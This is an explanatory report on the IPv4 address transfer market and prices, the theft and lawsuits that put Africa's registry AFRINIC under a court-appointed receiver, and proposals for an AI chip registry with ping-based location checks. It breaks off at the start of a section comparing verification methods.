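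APNIC stopped requiring buyers to show that they needed addresses when it reached its final /8 in 2011, then restored the requirement, mainly so that ARIN would allow sales into its region. Its members debated dropping the requirement again in 2017. Supporters said that this would save about 800 emails a year, and that APNIC had refused only one transfer for lack of need in the previous 12 months. Opponents feared speculation, and APNIC kept the requirement. It is unclear how much the requirement limited purchases, because nobody counted the buyers who asked for less or never applied because of it.

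The table combines these rules with APNIC's count of transfers, by the region that received the addresses.

| Registry | Sales since | What a buyer must show | Transfers, 2025 | Addresses, 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPE NCC | 2008 | Membership | 4,196 | 22.3 |
| ARIN | 2009 | Use of half the block within 24 months | 703 | 8.4 |
| APNIC | 2010 | A detailed plan for 24 months | 706 | 2.4 |
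| LACNIC | 2016 | Need, as for a new allocation | 12 | 0.2 |
| AFRINIC | By 2018 | Need | 2 | Under 0.1 |

The ARIN row is probably far too low, so the table is weak evidence that there is more trade where there is no test. APNIC's tables show only three transfers into ARIN's region up to the end of 2015, while Livadariu and colleagues counted 309 in ARIN's own log by September of that year. The tables seem to leave out most sales between American organisations.

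This may also explain why brokers report more trade than APNIC, which counted 33.4 million addresses transferred in 2025. CircleID's *2025 IPv4 Market Report*, which uses figures from IPv4.Global, puts that year's total at over 40 million, and CircleID's *June IPv4 Trends*, by the head of the broker Brander Group, puts it at 58.1 million. Brander counted another 29.7 million in the first half of 2026.

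### Prices from 2011 to 2026

Most of the public price data comes from one broker, IPv4.Global, which publishes the sales it arranges.

| Date | Price per address |
|---|---|
| April 2011, Nortel | $11.25 |
| Before 2016 | Just under $10 |
| 2019 to mid-2020 | $20 to $25 |
| End of 2020 | About $27 |
| December 2021 | About $55 |
| End of 2022 | $40 to $60 |
| End of 2023 | $26 to $40 |
| January 2026 | $22 on average, $9 for one /14 |
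| October 2026 | $14 for a /16 or larger, $24.20 for a /22 to /24 |

APNIC's *IPv4 address markets* (2021) records that the price of an address took seven years to rise from just under $10 to $20, then doubled within 2021. APNIC later explained the rise as self-reinforcing. Networks bought early because they expected addresses to cost more the next year, and holders delayed selling for the same reason, so fewer blocks came to market. Amazon was the largest buyer. Once it and the other big data-centre companies had bought what they expected to need, the remaining buyers could not sustain the price.

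Prices fell most for large blocks. According to CircleID's *IPv4 Market Update*, a /16 cost nearly $33 an address in January 2025 and under $15 by September, while blocks of /22 to /24 fell from about $35 to $28. The spread of IPv6 probably contributed to the fall. Devices that can use both protocols usually prefer IPv6, so a network that shares its IPv4 addresses among customers needs fewer of them as IPv6 spreads.

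Prices have since recovered somewhat, with large blocks up more than 40% from their January low, according to CircleID's *October 2026 IPv4 Market Report* (2026). Brokers attribute the rise to networks using addresses rather than reselling them, though brokers also gain when customers believe prices are rising.

Speculators who bought at the peak have lost heavily. A /16 bought at $50 an address in late 2021 cost about $3.3 million and would sell for about $0.9 million in October 2026.

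### Who sold and who bought

Early recipients supplied much of the market. Livadariu and colleagues found that 63% of the space sold up to September 2015 was legacy space. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold 8 million addresses, half of its /8, in 2017. Amateur Radio Digital Communications, a non-profit, sold Amazon 4 million addresses that had been set aside for radio hobbyists. Amazon paid $108 million, or about $27 each, according to *IPv4 addresses* by SIDN, which runs the Netherlands' .nl domain. At the end of 2025 Amazon was advertising about 157 million addresses.

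George, an economist, also finds that cloud providers and data centres are the biggest buyers. Most purchases are much smaller. In Livadariu and colleagues' data, 87% of the blocks bought within RIPE NCC's region were /20s or smaller.

By APNIC's count, holders registered in the United States transferred the most addresses in 2025 (11.7 million), followed by those in Brazil (7.1 million) and Germany (4.4 million). Holders registered in Britain received the most (7.6 million), followed by those in the United States (5.5 million) and Germany (5.2 million).

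Over 55% of the addresses transferred in 2025 were first allocated between 2000 and 2012, when registries checked every applicant's need. Some of these transfers were mergers, but many organisations that had once shown need could later spare the addresses, in some cases perhaps because their networks had shrunk or they had started sharing addresses among customers.

### Did sales bring idle addresses into use?

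Livadariu and colleagues compared the registries' transfer lists with surveys that sent a test message to every allocated address every two to four months. The share of a block's addresses that answered tended to rise after a sale, and buyers advertised most of the space, so the researchers saw no sign of hoarding. But their data end in 2015, before the price began its long rise, so speculators had less reason to buy addresses and hold them.

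APNIC concludes that the market has not done much to bring idle addresses into use. The number of allocated addresses that nobody advertised grew from 600 million in 2000 to 900 million in 2010, and was still around 800 million a decade later, after several years of legal trade. Transfers since 2012 total about 342 million addresses, or 9.3% of the allocated total, and that figure counts some blocks more than once.

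*A first look at the misuse and abuse of the IPv4 Transfer Market*, a study of 30,335 transfers between 2009 and 2019, found that 97% of the transferred addresses were routed both in the year before the transfer and in the year after. Sellers mostly sold blocks that were already routed but thinly used, and buyers used them more fully. Unrouted blocks tended to stay off the market.

About 26% of transfers involved only part of an allocation. Engineers had long feared that a market would break up address blocks in this way and overload the world's routers. But these fragments make up about 6% of all IPv4 allocation records, which APNIC does not regard as a serious problem.

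### Sales that nobody reported

Livadariu and colleagues also looked for unreported sales by searching routing data from 2004 to 2015 for address blocks whose announcements had moved from one network to another. They excluded moves within a single organisation, brief hijacks and temporary changes that operators make to steer traffic. The method caught more than 90% of the reported sales that were detectable in routing data.

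The study's method also flagged many moves that were not sales, such as when a company changes providers and has the new one announce its block. Domain-name and registry records narrowed the list enough for a person to check it by hand. The study therefore offers a way to investigate suspicious blocks, but it does not estimate how much trade goes unreported.

APNIC's attempt to measure unreported sales has the same limit. About 29,000 routes had moved to a different network by the end of 2025, and only 7% of them matched an entry in the transfer logs of the previous two years. The other 93% is only an upper bound on unreported sales of this kind, because most of those moves probably had ordinary causes.

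Reported sales don't match the routing data well either. For 65% of the blocks in the misuse study, the network announcing the block did not change around the official transfer date. In 15% of cases, the buyer was already announcing the block a year earlier. Perhaps some buyers had leased the block first, or had finished a private deal and registered it later. The researchers also found that 951 of the 15,663 route authorisations covering transferred blocks named a different network from the one announcing the block. For 40% of the affected blocks, the mismatch lasted more than a year.

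### Leasing

In a lease, the tenant uses the addresses while the owner remains the registered holder. APNIC describes the choice between buying and leasing as a bet on the future of IPv4. A network that expects scarcity to last should buy, because it will gain if the price rises, while one that expects IPv6 to take over should lease, to avoid being left with an asset nobody wants.

Leases are private contracts, and no registry lists them. The leasing company IPXO had 0.7 million addresses on lease at the start of 2022 and 9.2 million by the end of 2025. That is only a small part of the trade, since the leased blocks inferred by Du and others covered 4.1% of the IPv4 space. Beverly and colleagues compared that list with the blocks they had found entirely outside their registry's region. Leased blocks made up 27.3% of those from ARIN, 12.5% of those from AFRINIC, and none of those from the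 other three registries.

Average rents fell by 15% in 2025 while average sale prices fell by half, so rent as a share of sale price rose by about 70%. APNIC can't explain why rents fell less than prices, but the change makes leasing more attractive to owners who might otherwise sell.

Needs tests probably also encourage leasing. A buyer needs the registry to approve a transfer, but a tenant needs only the owner's permission. A company that ARIN or APNIC would turn down can therefore rent the same block, and the registry may never learn who is using it. This undermines much of the case for testing buyers. CircleID's *How Regional Internet Registries Should Adapt to Current Markets*, by an IPXO co-founder, calls the tests a bottleneck left over from another era. IPXO profits from the trade in addresses, but the same complaint persuaded RIPE NCC's members in 2014.

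### Abuse of transferred blocks

Addresses used for spam or malware eventually end up on blacklists. If the operator can sell or return them and buy others with a clean record, it can start again. The misuse study tested for this by comparing transfers with a decade of blacklist reports. Transferred blocks made up 16% of the address space but contained 61% of the blacklisted addresses. (The 16% exceeds APNIC's figure, probably because it includes the American sales that APNIC's tables omit.) For every kind of abuse except spam, a transferred block was between 4 and 25 times as likely as others to contain a blacklisted address.

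Most of the listings came after the transfer, and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded large cloud companies, whose customers often misuse rented servers. Networks with a history of hijacking were also unusually active as both buyers and sellers. Part of the gap may arise because idle blocks cannot host malware and buyers tend to fill the blocks they buy, but that would hardly explain a 25-fold difference.

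None of the registries' transfer rules deals with sales to malware hosts. ARIN checks that the seller is the true holder and that the buyer has a use for the addresses, and a sale to a malware host can meet both conditions.

### Different rules in different regions

Traders soon looked for ways to exploit differences between the regions' rules. In the years when ARIN would not approve sales into RIPE NCC's region, one address trader suggested that American legacy holders could move their blocks from ARIN's register to RIPE NCC's, which had no test. The idea failed because there was no procedure for leaving a registry. A multinational company with a subsidiary in each region can more easily take advantage of the differences by buying wherever the rules suit it best. APNIC reports that some buyers pay more for blocks from a preferred registry.

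Regional rules have also isolated Africa, the region with the fewest addresses. ARIN approves transfers to and from APNIC, RIPE NCC and LACNIC, but not AFRINIC. An African network that needs more addresses than AFRINIC will allocate cannot have an American block transferred to AFRINIC, even if it can pay. It can still lease a block, or buy one through a subsidiary on another continent.

### Better use or a reward for being early?

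The registries' experience supports Rekhter and colleagues' 1996 argument that holders would give up spare addresses if paid for them. Appeals to public spirit had brought back little legacy space, but holders had sold millions of legacy addresses by 2015. A rising price also gives every network a reason to share addresses more efficiently or adopt IPv6, even if it never buys addresses.

The money from address sales, though, goes to organisations that received their addresses for nothing, often because they asked before supply was a concern. SIDN argued in *IPv4 address prices go through the roof* that charging high prices for something that was recently free puts small firms and newcomers at an unfair disadvantage, and saw a growing case for government intervention. Newcomers also pay more per address. In October 2026 a /22 block, which has 1,024 addresses, cost about $24,800, or about 70%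 more per address than a large block. A provider that joined RIPE NCC in 2018 got the same number of addresses for its membership fees.

Falling prices and leasing have made this less painful, and some owners can now also borrow against their holdings, according to SIDN's *IPv4 address block prices continue to fall*. But the criticism is about who gets the proceeds, which cheaper addresses don't change. The registries never tried to recover much of the gain. ARIN charges the same $500 processing fee for a /24 as for a /8, which would be worth about $235 million at October 2026 prices. A levy proportional to the price could have paid for addresses or IPv6 equipment in poorer countries, but it would also have given sellers a new reason to keep their deals out of the registry.

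## How did Africa's address registry come to be run by a court-appointed receiver?

AFRINIC, the address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, has been in receivership since September 2023. A court appointed a receiver, an outsider who runs the company, because lawsuits had left AFRINIC without a working board. Most of the suits came from Cloud Innovation, a company that fought an attempt to take back the 6.3 million AFRINIC addresses it held. When that dispute began, AFRINIC was still dealing with the theft of about 4 million addresses, which involved one of its senior employees.

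### The theft from inside

Ernest Byaruhanga was the second person AFRINIC hired, in 2004, and became its policy coordinator. AFRINIC (2021) published an audit that does not name him but describes a dismissed employee who abused his hostmaster rights, which let him edit the registry's records, to assign addresses from the free pool to a company he owned. The company then sold them.

The audit found 2,371,584 addresses that had left the free pool without any justification. Whois listed them under organisations that had no right to them, and some were labelled as legacy space, so the new holders needed no contract and paid no fees. Another 1,799,168 addresses were genuine legacy space, mostly belonging to South African companies and public bodies that had merged, changed their names or closed. Somebody had altered the whois entries for these blocks, and between 2012 and 2015 some were given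 contact emails at newly registered domains that matched the old company.

Ron Guilmette, a freelance researcher in California, had tracked such blocks since 2016 because addresses meant for African organisations kept ending up with marketing firms on other continents. Krebs on Security (2019) describes how he came to suspect an insider. He found signs that someone had altered AFRINIC's documents to change the holder of blocks once assigned to Infoplan, a South African company that had become part of a state agency in 1998. Ugandan government records showed that Byaruhanga had registered a private company called ipv4leasing after joining AFRINIC. At least six blocks linked to its website had belonged to a defunct company in Cameroon. Spamhaus traced junk email from those addresses to Adconion, the marketing firm whose staff also hijacked neglected blocks with forged letters.

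Guilmette worked with Jan Vermeulen of the South African news site MyBroadband, which published the story on 1 September 2019. AFRINIC had already received a Mauritian court order in March, requested by the FBI, about suspicious activity in several blocks. In July its board commissioned an investigation with help from APNIC. AFRINIC says it dismissed Byaruhanga after APNIC reported in December, whereas Krebs on Security says he resigned in October. The Associated Press, in an investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2021), could not find him for comment or establish whether the police had questioned him or whether he had acted alone.

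An outsider could follow this trail because old whois records, domain registrations and company files were public. A confidential registry of AI chips would lack this check on its staff.

The audit gives the position in December 2020:

| | From AFRINIC's free pool | Legacy space |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses affected | 2,371,584 | 1,799,168 |
| Settled | 1,060,864 reclaimed | 467,968 restored to the old record, 394,496 moved to the holder's parent company |
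| Unsettled | 1,310,720 held by two companies | 936,704 in dispute |

AFRINIC had therefore settled about 46% of the total. Some holders had bought their blocks and could show AFRINIC the sales contracts. Others went to court. Israeli businessman Elad Cohen, Afri Holdings and another company asked for an injunction in June 2020 and did not withdraw the request until June 2023.

Better bookkeeping might have exposed part of the theft years earlier. Auditors checked 2,824 allocations and found only nine with no application on file, all made to one company in 2012 and 2013. AFRINIC now has a senior employee review every request, requires staff to sign their changes with a personal cryptographic key, and compares its membership database with whois every day.

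### Cloud Innovation's addresses

Cloud Innovation is a Seychelles company owned by Lu Heng, a businessman based in Hong Kong. AFRINIC gave it a first block in July 2013 and three more over the next three years, for a total of 6,291,456 addresses. That was about 5% of Africa's total and more than Kenya had. The Associated Press valued the addresses at about $150 million in 2021. At October 2026 prices for large blocks, they would fetch roughly $88 million.

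Lu's emails from 2013 show that he told AFRINIC his customers would be in China, where they would use the addresses for VPNs to get around the government's blocks on foreign websites. He says his company had left that business by 2016 or 2017 and moved into leasing addresses. Its major clients have included the state-owned operators China Telecom and China Mobile.

In June 2020, during its audit, AFRINIC asked Cloud Innovation to explain apparent breaches of its contract, according to News Sentinel's *Litigation between the African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) and Cloud Innovation*, which takes the registry's side. AFRINIC sent a formal breach letter on 10 March 2021. Its chief executive, Eddy Kayihura, told Lu that the addresses were not serving the African region, contrary to Lu's justification for them.

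### The lawsuits of 2021

Cloud Innovation won a temporary injunction on 29 March 2021. A judge set it aside on 7 July, and AFRINIC then revoked the company's addresses. AFRINIC's *Court Cases*, a list of about 95 proceedings, records four new filings by Cloud Innovation between 9 and 13 July. On 15 July AFRINIC promised the court that it would respect the old injunction until the judges decided an appeal. The company got its addresses and its membership back.

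On 23 July, Cloud Innovation persuaded another judge to freeze AFRINIC's bank accounts as security for its claim for damages. The freeze covered up to $50 million, according to Techweez's *Afrinet Internet Registry Placed Under Receivership* (2023). AFRINIC's fees are deliberately low, and it kept going with help from a fund of more than $2 million that the regional registries had set up. The court declared the freeze void on 15 October.

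Cloud Innovation also sued for defamation, seeking $80 million, and had already asked for $1.8 billion in a separate petition about AFRINIC's register of members. In September 2021 it tried to seize the 6.9 million addresses that AFRINIC had not yet allocated, but the court refused within days. AFRINIC (2022) announced in February that it had won the appeal over the first injunction. By then Cloud Innovation had obtained another injunction, in a case that began in December 2021 and remains open.

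AFRINIC won most of the early rulings but never recovered the addresses. No court has held a full trial on whether Cloud Innovation broke its contract.

### How AFRINIC lost its board

AFRINIC's eight elected directors serve staggered three-year terms, so members must vote every year to keep the board full. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies who controls the internet's names and numbers, says the lawsuits stopped AFRINIC from holding elections and making policy. In May and June 2022, the court granted injunctions to three companies, including Lu's Larus Cloud Service. According to the group's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025), AFRINIC has had no functioning board since 2022 and later also lost its chief executive.

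In July 2022 AFRINIC failed to have Cloud Innovation treated as a vexatious litigant, someone who abuses the courts with repeated or baseless claims. In *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* (2022), Lu told RIPE NCC's members that the ruling proved his company had a legitimate case to bring to trial.

Cloud Innovation asked for a receiver in March 2023. On 12 September the court appointed Vasoodayven Virasami, the country's Official Receiver. According to ICANN (2023), he was to preserve AFRINIC as it was, organise a board election and ensure the registry got a new chief executive. AFRINIC's appeal failed in October 2024. Virasami never completed an election, and Gowtamsingh Dabee replaced him in February 2025.

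AFRINIC serves a whole continent but is legally an ordinary Mauritian company with no international immunity (Tanaka, 2026). A single national court could therefore freeze its money and choose who ran it. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that helps build internet infrastructure, told the Associated Press that AFRINIC's leaders had never made the alliances with African governments that might have protected it.

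### Two elections in 2025

Dabee appointed a committee of British barristers to vet board candidates. No committee member came from AFRINIC's region. Members who wanted to vote online had to send notarised proof that they could act for their organisation. *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), by South Africa's association of internet providers, ISPA, called this process relatively complicated.

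Two organisations tried to stop the vote because they feared that Cloud Innovation had too much influence. An association of Tanzanian internet providers obtained an order on 13 June 2025 that delayed it, and ICANN asked the court to replace the vetting committee. On 19 June the judge dismissed both challenges, holding that ICANN had no standing and had not acted reasonably. The Internet Governance Project also thought that ICANN had overreached by distrusting the legal process that was restoring AFRINIC.

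Voting in person took place on 23 June. AFRINIC's bylaws let a member carry proxies for at most five others, but Dabee's rules also let people vote with a power of attorney, a signed document that authorises one person to act for another. The rules set no limit on how many one person could use. Viewers of AFRINIC's video feed reported people arriving with large numbers of these documents, and some members who came to vote found that someone else already had a power of attorney in their name.

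The committee suspended the vote that afternoon. Dabee found one forged document and annulled the election. ICANN (2025) demanded a full account of the investigation, because several other members had also complained of powers of attorney they had never authorised. ICANN also objected that the Number Resource Society, an advocacy group with ties to Lu, seemed to have a list of the registered voters and had sent them the names of its preferred candidates under AFRINIC's logo.

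ICANN also warned members about a news outlet that published more than 50 articles on AFRINIC in two weeks. ICANN understood from a message by the outlet's editor-in-chief that Cloud Innovation's chief executive funded it. The context suggests that the outlet was BTW Media.

Cloud Innovation went to court to have the results of the annulled election declared. On 9 July it also asked for AFRINIC to be wound up, arguing that only a court-supervised liquidation could protect the networks that depend on the registry. ICANN called this an attempt by a single member to gain control for its own commercial interests. The Mauritian prime minister responded by having AFRINIC designated a "Declared Company", a special status under the country's company law.

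Dabee ran another election in September, and the court refused a last request to stop it. AFRINIC reports record turnout. The new directors took office, and on 8 October Dabee applied to end the receivership (AFRINIC, 2025).

### Where things stood in late 2026

Fourteen months after the election, AFRINIC had both a board and a receiver. The board has appointed Mike Silber as chief executive, starting in January 2027, but it needed Dabee's consent, according to NRO's *AFRINIC Appoints Mike Silber as Chief Executive Officer*. Cloud Innovation opposes ending the receivership and has asked the court for a different receiver. Other critics suspect Dabee of being too close to Cloud Innovation. CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?*, an opinion piece, calls for a fuller explanation of his business connections. Dabee has publicly answered such allegations.

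Some normal work has resumed. The receiver has approved new allocations, though Cloud Innovation says he had no authority to do so, and the board has ratified a transfer policy, which another company is challenging. In November members discussed six draft policies at a meeting in Cape Town. Tredger (2026), in *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*, described the meeting as a call for members to take part again.

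Cloud Innovation's place on the Mauritian company register is also in dispute. An organisation that holds addresses from AFRINIC is a "resource member" and can vote in board elections. An entry on the company register as a "member" is different, because company law attaches rights to it, including a say in who the directors are. Cloud Innovation has appeared there three times, and was the only resource member on the register when others noticed the first entry:

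- **April 2025.** The Registrar of Companies added Cloud Innovation. The court later found that the registrar had done so without waiting for the legal formalities, and AFRINIC told members that the entry was an error.
- **May 2026.** The name appeared on 13 May and had gone by 22 May, according to BTW Media's *AFRINIC vanishing member register*.
- **October 2026.** Cloud Innovation took steps on 2 October to enforce a court order, and the name returned with the date 9 October. On 29 October Dabee served the registrar with a legal notice demanding its removal.

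Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC each rely on a different ruling from June 2025 (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). An order of 11 June directed AFRINIC and the registrar to add Cloud Innovation as a member, and Dabee had undertaken in writing to do his part within 15 days. Eight days later, in an oral ruling, the court described the company as simply a resource member. Only the court can say how the two rulings fit together. If the entry stands, Cloud Innovation could gain rights over AFRINIC that no other address holder has.

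The petition to dissolve AFRINIC is also unresolved, and Cloud Innovation wants to choose the liquidator. On 14 May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the case, according to AFRINIC (2026). An unnamed judge interviewed for CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* said the case is due back in court in February 2027, but no published order confirms that date.

### A regional trust or a record keeper?

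AFRINIC and ICANN argue that addresses are a public resource that the registry holds in trust for its region. Organisations get them for a stated purpose, under a contract that sets conditions on their use. If a company could take millions of nearly free addresses meant for Africa and rent them out elsewhere, the requirement to show need would mean little and fewer addresses would be left for African providers.

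Lu rejects the idea that addresses belong to a region. In *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, he argues that a registry should protect the records without controlling who owns addresses, where they move or how they are used commercially. He told the Associated Press that registries are "just bookkeepers" and that ARIN and RIPE NCC routinely allow their addresses to be used outside their regions. AFRINIC's bylaws did not expressly bar outsiders from obtaining addresses, and Lu had told staff about his Chinese customers before he received any addresses.

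That disclosure is probably Lu's best point, since AFRINIC can hardly complain of a use it knowingly approved. But the 2013 emails concerned VPNs, and the business later changed to leasing. What Lu told AFRINIC when he applied for the later blocks would matter, but neither he nor the chief executives of the time would discuss those applications. The bookkeeper argument fits less well with how he obtained the addresses. AFRINIC could give him 6.3 million of them for little more than a membership fee only because it had the power to ration them, and he objects to the conditions that came with that power.

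Recent measurements support AFRINIC's claim about where the addresses are used. On 24 October 2026 the data company IPinfo detected 461,393 AFRINIC addresses outside the region, of which 375,808, or 81%, were in Cloud Innovation's blocks. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa Linked to a Single Company* argues that this justifies asking the company for an explanation but does not prove a breach. Those 375,808 addresses are only about 6% of Cloud Innovation's holding.

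Leasing is also in dispute. In May 2026 AFRINIC obtained an interim order against Cloud Innovation after its affiliate Larus published claims that the court had approved leasing AFRINIC addresses. AFRINIC (2026) called the claims false, and Cloud Innovation has asked the court to lift the order.

### Capture by staff, by voters and by lawsuit

A registry is captured when someone with a private interest controls it or can stop it from working. Staff, members and litigants have each captured AFRINIC or tried to.

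Staff who steal depend on secrecy. Byaruhanga could edit records, and few people compared them with the applications, so he did not need to change any policy or win any vote. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have made the theft harder, and publishing the history of each record would have helped outsiders find it.

Members can openly take over a registry through its elections. AFRINIC has more than 2,000 resource members, and many have little reason to follow its politics, so a well-organised group that collects their proxies can outvote the members who do follow them. Limits on proxies and reliable records of who may vote for each member protect against this. These safeguards have to be in place before the election, because a later dispute over the rules may end in court.

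APNIC's 2023 board election was also contested, but APNIC has continued to allocate addresses and approve transfers without a receiver. The Internet Governance Project says the Number Resource Society campaigned to sway votes, and sometimes to buy them, in both APNIC's and AFRINIC's regions. AFRINIC, however, had to hold its 2025 election with no board or chief executive, under rules written by an outsider and with several lawsuits in progress. The comparison suggests that a registry can survive a hard-fought election if the rest of the organisation works, but it is weak evidence on whether APNIC's voting rules were better.

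A litigant can disrupt a registry without votes or access to its database, and may not even need to win the case. Judges grant temporary orders quickly, before they have heard all the evidence, and such an order can freeze an account or block an election while the case continues. Lu's companies started more than half of the cases on AFRINIC's list. Cloud Innovation could justify legal costs that AFRINIC could barely afford, because it had addresses worth $150 million at stake.

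Yet members need access to the courts. Revoking a large block can cut off thousands of customers who have broken no rule, and a registry can make mistakes or have corrupt staff. Partial penalties, a reserve for legal costs and independent arbitration with a deadline might settle such disputes faster. AFRINIC demanded the return of every address, which gave Cloud Innovation a strong reason to fight.

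A chip registry could attract bigger lawsuits. At $30,000 a chip, 5,000 chips would be worth as much as Cloud Innovation's addresses were in 2021. If a registry barred an owner from buying or selling chips, the owner would probably sue, and the result might depend on which country the registry was in.

### Rules for replacing a registry

ICANN recognised AFRINIC under ICP-2, a 2001 document that sets criteria for establishing new registries. Procedures for checking whether existing registries still comply did not exist until December 2024. In June 2025 ICANN warned AFRINIC that it might begin a compliance review.

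The Number Resource Organization (NRO), the five registries' joint body, has drafted a replacement for ICP-2 that covers the whole life of a registry. NRO's *RIR Consultation Report* (2025) sets out the main provisions and what people thought of them:

| Stage | Draft of April 2025 | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The existing registries must agree unanimously before ICANN decides | Each existing registry gets a veto over new ones |
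| Audit | An independent auditor chosen by ICANN carries out periodic checks, plus extra ones if all the other registries ask | Members cannot demand an audit, and some suggested that 25% of them should be able to |
| Derecognition | A registry that no longer meets the requirements can lose its status by the same route as recognition, after a chance to recover | The draft lacks clear warnings, intermediate penalties and a plan to keep services running |

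Some commenters wanted ICANN to be able to take over a registry's services in an emergency, while others worried that even ICANN-led audits would take authority away from the registries' communities. The NRO has since prepared a second version and issued a status report on it for the first quarter of 2026.

If ICANN had withdrawn its recognition of AFRINIC, the lawsuits would have continued, and the company, its staff and its database would have remained in Mauritius under the court's control. Another registry could have taken over only with a current copy of the records. In July 2025 ICANN therefore proposed that all five registries regularly deposit their registration data with trusted outside custodians, and it pressed Dabee to say whether AFRINIC's own backups were in order.

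## What would a registry of AI chips record, and how could it be checked?

A registry of AI chips would record the identity, holder and location of every advanced chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has lacked such a record. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Researchers began publishing designs for a registry in 2023, and a bill before the US Congress would require some of the checks a registry would need.

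### Proposals since 2023

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was one of the first detailed designs for letting governments check whether anyone had trained a model beyond an agreed size. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare these with the developer's account of the training run. Inspectors can do this only if they know about the chips, so Shavit also wanted records of who owned them.

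Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald had a narrower aim, to stop smugglers from taking chips to China. In a 2023 working paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), they proposed a registry backed by random inspections. Ideally, they thought, no more than tens or hundreds of chips a year would get through, far fewer than a single AI laboratory needs.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggested an international registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so that governments would know how much computing power each country and company had. Each chip could carry a unique identifier. They warned that a registry might create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

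Work in 2025 and 2026 turned to verifying international agreements. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues to ban the largest training runs by treaty. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Baker and colleagues (2025) recommended ways to verify limits on computing power, audits of large training runs and bans on certain kinds of work. Ansari describes a plan by Ramiah and colleagues that combines a chip registry with a cap on how many operations each chip may perform.

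The records a registry needs depend on its purpose. An agency looking for smuggled chips needs to know each chip's identity, holder and approved site. Treaty inspectors would also need to know what the chip had computed. Scher and colleagues would register clusters rather than individual chips, which makes a much shorter list, but an owner could avoid registration by keeping each site just under the limit.

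### A chip's record from factory to scrapyard

All of these plans would need someone to report each change over a chip's lifetime. The table shows one way to divide this work.

| Event | Who could report it | What the entry gains | What could expose a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer and packaging plant | Model, serial number and a cryptographic key | The total does not match the number of processors that the foundry shipped |
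| Assembly | Server maker | The server that contains the chip | The buyer finds different serial numbers inside |
| Sale | Seller and buyer, separately | New holder and approved site | The two reports disagree |
| Move | Holder, before shipping | New site | A location check places the chip elsewhere |
| Failure | Holder and repair centre | Date out of service, and the replacement's serial number | The chip answers a later check |
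| Scrapping | Recycler | A closed entry | The chip turns up in another server |

The first step, entering each chip in the registry, matters most because the registry can't be used to detect the disappearance of a chip that was never entered. There are few foundries and packaging plants, so auditors could compare their output with the number of new entries, allowing for processors that fail testing.

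Chip failure is probably the easiest step to abuse. Suppose a company holds 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each and reports that 2% of them broke during the year. If all 200 still worked, the company could sell them for $6 million, and the registry would no longer expect to find them. The chip's designer could require the dead chip back before sending a replacement, as suppliers often do with expensive parts. For a chip out of warranty, the registry could ask for the module or a certificate from an approved recycler. The certificate is weaker evidence because a recycler can be bribed.

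If a company that held chips were sold whole, the holder's name and the chips' location would stay the same. Speculators in Europe used mergers to avoid a holding period on their internet addresses, and a chip registry would have the same gap unless it also recorded who owned each company.

### Who is responsible after a resale

Sastry and colleagues would make every seller in the supply chain report its sales. But one missing report breaks the chain of records, and the seller most likely to skip it is the one dealing with a smuggler. Internet address registries had a similar problem, because they knew which address blocks a provider had assigned to its customers only if the provider told them.

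*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends putting one body in charge instead. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. It would have to know the intended location of every chip and verify that the chip was there, however many times it changed hands. It would remain responsible for the chips even if a reseller disappeared.

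The central body would still rely on holders to report legitimate moves. But if a holder moved a chip without reporting it, the chip would start to fail its location checks, and the body would have a reason to investigate. The checks also depend on the registry, because they can only show where a chip is and need a record of where it should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise recommends combining the two.

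### How a ping-based check works

A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the distance *d* to the chip can be at most

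*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. Nothing outruns light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Over fibre, where signals are a third slower, the limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is the safer one to rely on, because radio links are faster than fibre.

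Suppose a chip's entry lists a data centre in Singapore. If a landmark in the same city gets an answer from the chip within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer the same landmark at the speed of light, and at least 26 over fibre.

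As in the whois tests by Beverly and colleagues, a fast reply is strong evidence of a chip's location if it really comes from that chip, but a slow reply proves little. Somebody would have to find out whether smuggling or a bad connection caused the delay.

Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. A server 1,500 kilometres away could confirm only that a chip was somewhere in a circle 3,000 kilometres across, which might include several countries. Several landmarks help because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the best accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres). Over fibre, 32 kilometres adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip. At that accuracy, a check could not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait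 in Malaysia, though it would easily detect a move to China.

### Why CSET favours pings and inspections

CSET's researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five kinds of method:

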